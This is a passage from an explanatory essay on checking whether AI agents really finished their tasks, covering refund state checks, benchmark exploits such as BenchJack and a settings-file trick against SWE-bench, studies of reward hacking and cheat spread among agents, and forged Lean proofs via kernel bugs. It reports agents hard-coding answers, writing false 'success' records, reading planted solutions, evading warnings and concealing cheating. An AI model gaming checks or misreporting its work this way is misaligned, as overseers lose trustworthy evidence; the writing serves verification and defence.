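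The check then has to read the system of record, the database or service that the shop treats as authoritative. It should use its own login and a channel that the agent can't write to. The agent's log isn't enough, and neither is the payment service's success message to the agent, since the browser test showed how that message can mislead. Park and Choi ran their evaluator in a separate container, cut off from the agent's network, and tested at the start of every run that the agent couldn't reach it. They also recommend logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones. A check that runs on the agent's own machine needs further protection.

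The record also has to come from this run of the task. A search for any £40 refund to the customer might find one from last month, and the agent could get credit for it. The shop can avoid this by saving a copy of the relevant records before the run, then looking afterwards for a new refund with the right order number. If payments can bounce, it should check again a few days later.

Finally, the check should look for side effects. Write $D$ for the set of changes that the task called for and $\Delta$ for the changes that actually happened between the start and end of the run. A loose check asks only whether the requested changes are among the actual ones:

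$$D \subseteq \Delta$$

An agent would pass this check if it refunded the kettle and also cancelled the customer's other order. The exact match that tau2-bench uses for airline and retail tasks amounts to a stricter condition:

$$\Delta = D$$

The stricter condition catches the cancelled order, but it can also reject good work if the task had two acceptable solutions and the tester listed only one. In a real shop, other people change the database at the same time, so the check would have to pick out the changes made through the agent's login and any further changes those triggered.

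### A check that never hears from the agent

Many tasks don't have a simple expected state, so a program can't make the comparison alone. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a checker for agents that carry out long tasks on a desktop computer. When the agent says it has finished, a separate language model receives the original instruction and access to the machine. This model can read files and query application data, but it can't use the editor to change them. It doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so it has to find the requested result itself. It rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a problem, the agent can try again, up to three times.

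In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's data contained only 8, so the checker sent the agent back. A judge reading the agent's account or looking at the downloaded file could easily have passed the agent's work.

On a benchmark of 108 tasks, the system fully completed 26.9% with the checker and 23.1% without it. Eight of the checker's nine final rejections were of flawed results, but it also passed 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. Most of the 68 had errors in content or reasoning, and Yang and colleagues judged that a check of structure, such as whether the right file existed in the right place, could have caught only 14. The checker had no answer key, so if it misread the source in the same way as the agent, it reached the same wrong answer. A check that doesn't rely on the agent's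 account is useful, but it doesn't supply the correct amount for a refund. The shop has to include that amount in the condition it writes beforehand.

### When the database gives the wrong answer

Some customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. In the notation above, $D$ is empty, so an idle agent satisfies even the strict condition.

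This flaw had a large effect on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In a talk about the work, Zhu said the idle agent beat o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 35% on the airline tasks. Some tasks also required the reply to contain a particular piece of text. When that text was as short as "4", an agent could pass by sending the customer all the data it had.

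The flaw also affects what Advani's method can find. Suppose an agent should refuse a refund but tells the customer it has issued one, without issuing it. The database is in the expected state, so the run passes a check of the database alone and nobody examines the false message. A better condition would include what the agent should have told the customer, and perhaps evidence that it looked up the ticket. That lookup is part of how the agent worked, which the final state can't show.

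The same limitation means that the check also passes agents that break a rule on the way to the right state. For example, an agent might refund the right amount without confirming the customer's identity. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success" and check the agent's procedure as well as the result. Advani reports that they found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that tau-bench had scored as successes. Their method relies partly on language-model judges, so those figures may share some of the judges' weaknesses described above. A program can enforce simple rules instead, for example by blocking a refund until the identity check is in the log.

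A state check also fails if the agent can write to the record being checked. AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, asks agents to record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani found that agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a result. That figure covers two agent designs that sometimes recorded failure, and two others never did, whatever the result. Such an entry is no better as evidence than the two-word message about the kettle, even though it is in a database. The fabricated documents in Guo and colleagues' study would similarly pass a check that looked only for a file with the right name.

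Removing the agent's write access isn't always possible. If the shop's agent has to mark orders as refunded, a "refunded" status shows only that something with write access set it. The shop could have the payment system set the status once the money has left, and allow the agent only to request refunds. It could also check the order against an outside party's record, such as the bank's.

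## Test suites that the agent can reach

When the task is to write software, the shop has no bank that can confirm the result, so it usually relies on tests. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose the shop's refund code has been ignoring discounts, and the shop asks its agent to fix it. One test might enter a £40 kettle sold at 12.5% off and check that the code returns £35. If that test failed yesterday and passes today, it looks like strong evidence that the agent has fixed the bug, because the shop wrote the test before the agent started and the agent can't change the result just by claiming success.

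But the agent can make the test pass without fixing the bug. It could add a line that returns £35 whenever the price is £40, which programmers call hard-coding. The test still works as intended but covers only one order. More tests would help, unless the agent changed the expected answers or made the testing software report a pass whatever the code did.

Whether the agent can interfere in this way depends on the trust boundary, which separates what the agent can change from what the verifier relies on. The agent should not be able to change anything in the trusted base. This is hard to ensure with tests, because they run code that the agent wrote.

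### How SWE-bench trusted its submissions

SWE-bench is a widely used set of coding tasks from real bug reports on GitHub. The agent submits a set of code changes called a patch. The evaluator applies the patch inside a container, an isolated environment for running software, then runs the project's tests there and reads the results.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw in this arrangement. The evaluator restores the known test files before it runs them, so an agent gains nothing by editing those. But the evaluator leaves in place any new files the patch adds. The testing software automatically loads certain settings files, which can change the results it reports. A patch that adds one nine-line settings file can make almost every SWE-bench task pass with the bugs still there. This works because the evaluator accepts results from inside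 the container, where the agent's submission can alter them.

The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's version history. Some tests also accepted wrong solutions, so even a pass without copying might not show that the code was correct. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

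### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | How it helps an agent cheat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container |
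| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can look up the solution | Part of NetArena published all 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench did this with some answers to database questions |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can give instructions to a language-model judge | WebArena pasted answers into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate them |
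| Weak string matching | The scorer looks only for a word or number | WebArena accepted long answers that happened to contain the right one |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task | MLE-bench didn't record a failure when a submission crashed the scorer |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator believes a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read the score from a file within the agent's reach |
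| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need | AgentBench gave one component control over the host machine's containers |

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for these flaws. It reads a benchmark's code to find where the agent's output reaches the scorer, checks for each class of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent during a run.

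BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks it was tried on, without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the database questions because the benchmark's tasks vary so much. Five of the other nine test programming and command-line work: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench. The remaining four are MLE-bench for machine learning, OSWorld for desktop software, WebArena for websites and NetArena for computer networks.

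BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The exploits behind the near-perfect scores relied most often on poor isolation or on trusting the agent's output, which can let an agent score well by rewriting the results, without understanding the questions.

Such an exploit is harder to find than to use. BenchJack could read the scoring code, which agents usually can't. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, looked for shortcuts without seeing that code and found ways to cheat on 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks. The tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with BenchJack, but seeing the scoring code probably helps a lot. Keeping it secret therefore makes a pass harder to fake, but only until someone publishes the exploit or the agent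 finds the code.

### Which benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues had another coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs blocked nearly all the original exploits. But on six of the ten benchmarks, BenchJack found new exploits that worked on at least half as many tasks as the originals had.

The other four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and on none in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks that stayed secure kept the agent well separated from the evaluator, scored the same work the same way every time, and read results in a fixed format. SWE-bench Pro only partly fits this pattern, because the main exploit against it had also relied on poor isolation.

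SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit. When the tests run in the same environment as the agent's work, a repair usually adds code that the submission can also interfere with. Fixing this means moving the evaluator to a place the submission can't change, which is closer to rebuilding the benchmark than to patching it.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a similar process with similar results. Repairs cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, which asks models to write fast code for graphics chips, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench.

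A rate of zero means only that these attackers found no exploit that worked, which falls well short of soundness.

The shop could copy the agent's source files for the refund code to a clean machine and test them there. That would leave behind any false results the agent had written on the old machine. But if the agent's code runs inside the same program as the tests, it can still interfere with them. A safer design runs the agent's code as a separate program with no access to the tests or the results. The grader sends that program an order, reads back a number and compares it with the expected value.

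An agent could then cheat only through the numbers its code returns. Hard-coding them is difficult if the grader chooses the orders at random after the agent has finished. If the code is wrong for a share $p$ of possible orders, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Code that gets 5% of orders wrong has about an 8% chance of passing 50 tests and a 0.6% chance of passing 100. But code that gets one order in 1,000 wrong still passes 100 tests about 90% of the time. The shop also needs a reliable way to work out the right refund for each random order, which may be almost as hard as writing the refund code.

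### How often agents cheat

BenchJack's scores show how easy faking can be for a program built to do it, but not how often an agent would cheat if someone just asked it to fix a bug.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models exploiting bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, so they evidently knew that users wouldn't approve.

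It can be hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this problem by changing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions. Code that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means the agent cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

Newer models score no better on this test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. But the same four models cheated at most 2% of the time on the benchmark from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), in which agents solve programming problems and could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. *EvilGenie* also found that a language-model judge was very good at spotting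 clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little. Advani's judges did much worse, perhaps because they read only conversations, whereas hard-coded answers are visible in the code.

### A folder with the answers in it

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark measures whether agents will use answers that someone seems to have left behind. In each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, they planted a folder containing the solution and the tests, with a note explaining that the files were for checking the benchmark. A monitoring program recorded every access to the files. The researchers tested five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

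| Model | No warning | Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Don't exploit an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

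Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because a manager can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a flaw that nobody has noticed. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but this could be chance because there were fewer than 90 runs per condition.

The figures leave out any cheating that didn't involve the planted files, and they include some cases where the agent was open about what it did. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Other cases look more like evasion. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the files in it, reasoning that this might be allowed.

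Agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks. But in half of the runs where an agent accessed them, it first did so within the first quarter of the run, so agents don't seem to have used the folder mainly as a last resort.

Among the four models also tested on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on the impossible tasks, so a model's "cheating rate" means little without a description of the test.

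### When a teammate's cheat has passed

How often a model cheats can also vary widely within one kind of task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents could instead submit correct code or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% when they could see a record showing that a teammate's cheat had passed and been labelled "accepted".

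Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4.1 reacted similarly, and a single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests two explanations, and there is some evidence for both. The "accepted" label may work as permission, or the cheat may show agents how to pass a test that honest code can't. In support of the first, agents with no teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. In support of the second, when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

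The shared record makes faking easier because the agent doesn't have to find an exploit itself, and the "accepted" label suggests that it won't be penalized for using one. A company whose agents share such a record would probably do better to delete a cheat than to mark it "rejected".

Cheating also spread when nothing carried a label. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always carry over. The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't measure how often a first cheat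 would appear in ordinary work.

### The lower rates of December 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

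By December there were reports that the newest models cheat much less. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that models from the two companies had the seven lowest cheating rates. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Two other recent models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. The estimates are imprecise, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

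Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, so this is closer to completing a task with a harmful side effect than to faking a test result. Gray Swan's cheating rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for the planted folder because they measure different things.

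Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still behave better if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem for fixed evaluations in general. The improvement between the two Claude models is still encouraging and matters to a manager choosing an agent, but it doesn't make a test suite any harder to fake. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of 10,000 coding tasks, the company would have about 80 false passes to find, and the test results alone wouldn't show which they were.

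### Matching a program that already exists

Some coding tasks come with a much better reference than a set of tests. Hobbyists who want to preserve or adapt an old video game often have only the finished program, as machine instructions, so they try to rebuild its source code, the version that programmers write and read. They can compile their source code into machine instructions and compare the result with the original game, byte by byte. An agent can do the same and keep revising its source code until no differences remain.

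Write $S$ for the agent's source code, $C$ for the compiler with its settings fixed, and $B$ for the original game. The check is

$$C(S) = B$$

The agent chooses only $S$. Years earlier, the game's makers settled $B$, so the agent can't pick a comparison that its work will pass. Hard-coding a few answers doesn't work either, because the comparison covers the whole program. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game will behave exactly like the original on the same machine, even in situations nobody tested.

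An agent that can replace the compiler could make it ignore the source and output a copy of the original game. The compiler and the comparison should therefore run on a machine that the agent can't change.

An agent could also fake completion without tampering with the check. It could paste the game's machine instructions into the source file as a block of data. The compiled program would match perfectly, but the agent would not have recovered any readable code. To prevent this, the check has to restrict what the source may contain as well as what it compiles to.

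Even when the agent's source is properly written and produces a match, its names may be misleading and its code may be hard to follow. Compiling usually discards comments and many of the names that programmers give to parts of their code, so many different source files can produce the same program. A match also doesn't show whether the code will still work after someone changes it or moves it to another kind of machine. Any bugs in the original game will be in the new version too, because the two programs must match.

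Most programming tasks have no finished program for the agent's code to match. If the shop already had correct refund code, it wouldn't need the agent to fix the old code.

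## Machine-checked proofs in Lean

A mathematical proof can show that the refund code is right for every possible order, while a hundred passing tests show this for only a hundred orders. A computer can check the proof without a correct program to compare against.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it, and a non-profit, the Lean FRO, develops it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that passes an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do this checking because there are so many steps. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than 13 million lines, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Nobody is going to read all of that, so people who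 believe the proof are mostly relying on the check.

### A theorem in two lines

Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the statement that there are two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The second line is the proof, which supplies 83 and 97 and has Lean check the rest by calculation. Lean expands this line into a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps, and passes it to the kernel. The kernel is a fairly small program that checks every step against a fixed set of rules.

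Finding the two factors by hand could take a while, but checking them takes one multiplication. If an agent writes 83 and 96, the kernel gets 7,968 and rejects the proof. If the statement asks for factors of 8,053, which is prime, nothing the agent writes on the second line should work. Nobody has to trust the agent, or the software that helped it write the proof, because the kernel checks the proof itself.

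Even much longer proofs take little processor time to check. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has 2.5 million lines. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, the official kernel can recheck all of it in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest alternative takes about one minute.

Proving a statement also differs from issuing a refund because a valid proof is both the completed work and the evidence of it. If Lean's kernel were perfect, an accepted proof would be an index signal.

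A single flaw in Lean's kernel can be enough to let an agent fake a proof of any statement. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof, and by the ordinary rules of logic anything follows from it. An agent that gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation and 0 = 1, each in a few more lines.

### What else has to hold

When someone says that a theorem "was checked in Lean", the listener usually assumes four things:

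- the formal statement says what people think it says
- the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms
- the submitted files didn't tamper with Lean or with the statement
- the kernel has no bug that the proof exploits

Each of these has failed at least once.

The theorem statement is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a shop asks for a proof that its code never refunds more than the customer paid. Code that refunds nothing meets that requirement, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof.

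Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a flawed Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target, this version requires that subtracting the target from their sum gives 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 gives 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in an online proof-checking service correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. In a separate check of 999,998 targets, 3 and 3 added up to the target only when it was 6.

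A mismatch can also arise when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof still proves its own formal statement, but Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written argument is right, because the AI translating it can reach the theorem by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, but a mathematician can often settle what a one-line theorem means by reading it.

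In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, says that AI-written Lean code is important evidence, but only after some further tests. By mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's collection.

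Extra axioms are easier to spot, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as true without proof, and most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. In March 2026, someone uploaded a Lean "proof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, that took two of its own steps as axioms and openly labelled them. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unwritten parts of a proof, and it normally prints a warning when a proof contains one. In 2025, the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a flaw in an older version, Lean 4.9.0, which failed to report a problem with some unfinished proofs. The flaw was in Lean's error reporting rather than its kernel, but a grader that checked only for error messages would have counted those proofs as finished.

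A Lean file can tamper with its own checking because it can run programs while Lean compiles it, a feature called metaprogramming. Mathematicians use this to add notation and automate tedious steps, but an agent could use it to change what the word "theorem" does or to overwrite the checker on disk. A post in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, which records the Lean community's discussions, shows a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made this way. The file planted a malformed number that was neither greater than 2⁶³ − 1 nor less than or equal to it, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction. Lean listed only one axiom for the proof, a standard one. The fake also passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, two tools for rechecking proofs, and its author thought it could in principle have claimed real bounties.

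Other parts of Lean can mislead people too. The security company Trail of Bits found another nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue ticks beside the proof in Lean 4.33.1. The ticks resulted from a bug in a function that cuts up text, not from a fault in the kernel's logic.

### What Comparator guarantees

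Different checks catch different ways of faking a Lean proof. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote six small misleading files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All six compiled. Listing the axioms exposed two, and running the compiled result through the kernel again exposed one more. The other three passed every automatic check, and only reading their statements and definitions revealed the trick.

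The Lean FRO built a tool that automates most of this for proofs from somebody who may be trying to cheat. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* explains, the person setting the task writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and a blank where the proof should go. The agent supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's programs can change.
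2. It exports the results as plain data.
3. It checks that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both files.
4. It compares the axioms in the proof with a permitted list.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

A pass means the agent has proved the statement in the challenge file using only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Comparator therefore separates the submission from the grader, which SWE-bench did not do.

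The guarantee depends on six assumptions. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy. The solution must not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, because its programs could have altered the challenge. The supporting tools must be installed, the sandbox must work, and Comparator must not run with administrator rights. Lean's kernel must also be correct. If nanoda is switched on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

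Comparator can't check whether a challenge is sensible. Some challenges require an answer as well as a proof. For example, a solver might have to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by filling in a blank and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to what they wrote. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, challenges of this kind always need another verifier, possibly a human.

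### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive searches had never found an exception.

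On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The disproof contained no placeholders or extra axioms, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

The disproof exploited the way Lean handles new types of object. A file can define a type by listing the ways to build an object of that type. Some definitions place the new type inside another one, and for these the kernel generates a simplified version and checks that instead. The simplification dropped any parameter that didn't appear in the objects, so the kernel never checked it. The disproof hid a malformed expression there, which read a component from the wrong kind of object. This made it possible to prove `False`, and the disproof followed from that.

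Nanoda did check the parameter, but the old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a component of an object, nanoda didn't check that the component belonged to that kind of object. The disproof therefore relied on an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and that nanoda checked but wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available, about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. De Moura says Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

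On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later. According to Lean's 2026 release notes for the patched version, 4.32.2, Kumar made the discovery, and the exploit worked even through Comparator. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same bug to prove 0 = 1 on an unpatched version with Lean's strictest kernel checking switched on.

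Lean would have rejected the malformed expression in ordinary source code, so the disproof used metaprogramming to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could write the compiled file directly. The kernel has to catch bad definitions wherever they come from.

### Whether a second checker helps

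Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down whenever the first one does. A kernel that does more has more places for bugs, and Paulson argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel when simpler rules could handle some of it.

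De Moura replies, in effect, that the second checker did make the forgery harder. The forgery required two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. The bugs found over the next few weeks support his view more than Paulson's, though not completely.

| Fixed in Lean | What went wrong | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel skipped a parameter, as in the Collatz case | An old version did |
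| 4.33.0 (10 August) | The kernel failed to recognise that some types could be propositions | No |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Earlier comparisons changed the result of later ones | No |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | The kernel treated a malformed type as an ordinary one | Yes |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | A counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | No |

The third bug was in how the kernel decided whether two expressions were equal. To save time, it remembered the pairs it had already matched, and if it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal. But a direct test sometimes failed to match A with C, so the answer depended on which pairs the kernel had tested first. Lean's 2026 notes on version 4.33.1 report that an OpenAI agent used this bug in two different exploits, and that nanoda caught both.

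Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the malformed type because it had the same weakness. Checkers are even more likely to share bugs when one is modelled on another. Lean4lean, which follows the official kernel closely, also had the Collatz bug. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean isn't really an independent implementation.

An agent that knows the bugs in both kernels can write a fake proof that targets them together. Multiplying the two kernels' failure rates would therefore badly underestimate the risk that such a proof passes both.

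### The search for more bugs

Lean's soundness record had looked excellent until July. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its release history. In March 2026, people searched several proof assistants for such bugs with help from Claude Opus 4.6. They found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, an older system, and none in Lean's official kernel.

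The official kernel apparently did have bugs at the time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that version 4.28.0, released months before the Collatz case, accepts the same exploit. The Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* shows that this version also accepts a false proof based on the malformed type. The March searches probably missed both bugs, so finding nothing was weaker evidence than it seemed.

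Newer models did better. On 22 July, three days before the Collatz disproof, Lean fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's 2026 notes on that fix, Comparator was unaffected because the exploit had to run inside the same program as the kernel. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to look for more bugs. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 list two soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, that could get a false proof past Comparator if it used only Lean's own kernel. Selsam's work then led to the three fixes in version 4.33.1.

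Those last three bugs need a specially constructed input, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0. A mathematician writing an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one. But a checker can't assume that an agent trained to get proofs accepted is honest.

Lean proofs have since become harder to fake. Version 4.35.0, released in October, comes with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote a consistency proof for one of the new kernels, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. It shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so unless set theory is inconsistent, no programming mistake in con-leche's own code can make it accept a proof of `False`.

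The proof of con-leche's consistency doesn't rule out mistakes in the software that compiles and runs con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, which is slightly circular, but a false proof would have had to exploit a bug in that kernel without Breitner noticing.

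The Lean Kernel Arena also turns known exploits into public tests. In late November, it had 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs, and the official kernel in version 4.35.0 rejected all 97. These tests don't show whether the kernel would reject new exploits, so Con-leche's consistency proof is better evidence because it also covers proofs that nobody has tried.

Size remains a problem. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale that far. The largest proofs, which are the hardest for people to read, may therefore get the fewest independent checks.

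### How long a fake could last

A Lean proof is arguably among the hardest completion signals to fake when Comparator checks it with several up-to-date kernels and an expert has read the statement, which should be short. To fake one, an agent would have to find an unknown bug that it could exploit in every kernel, or break out of the sandbox. Lean's maintainers publish its bugs and usually fix them quickly, and each fix protects everyone who upgrades.

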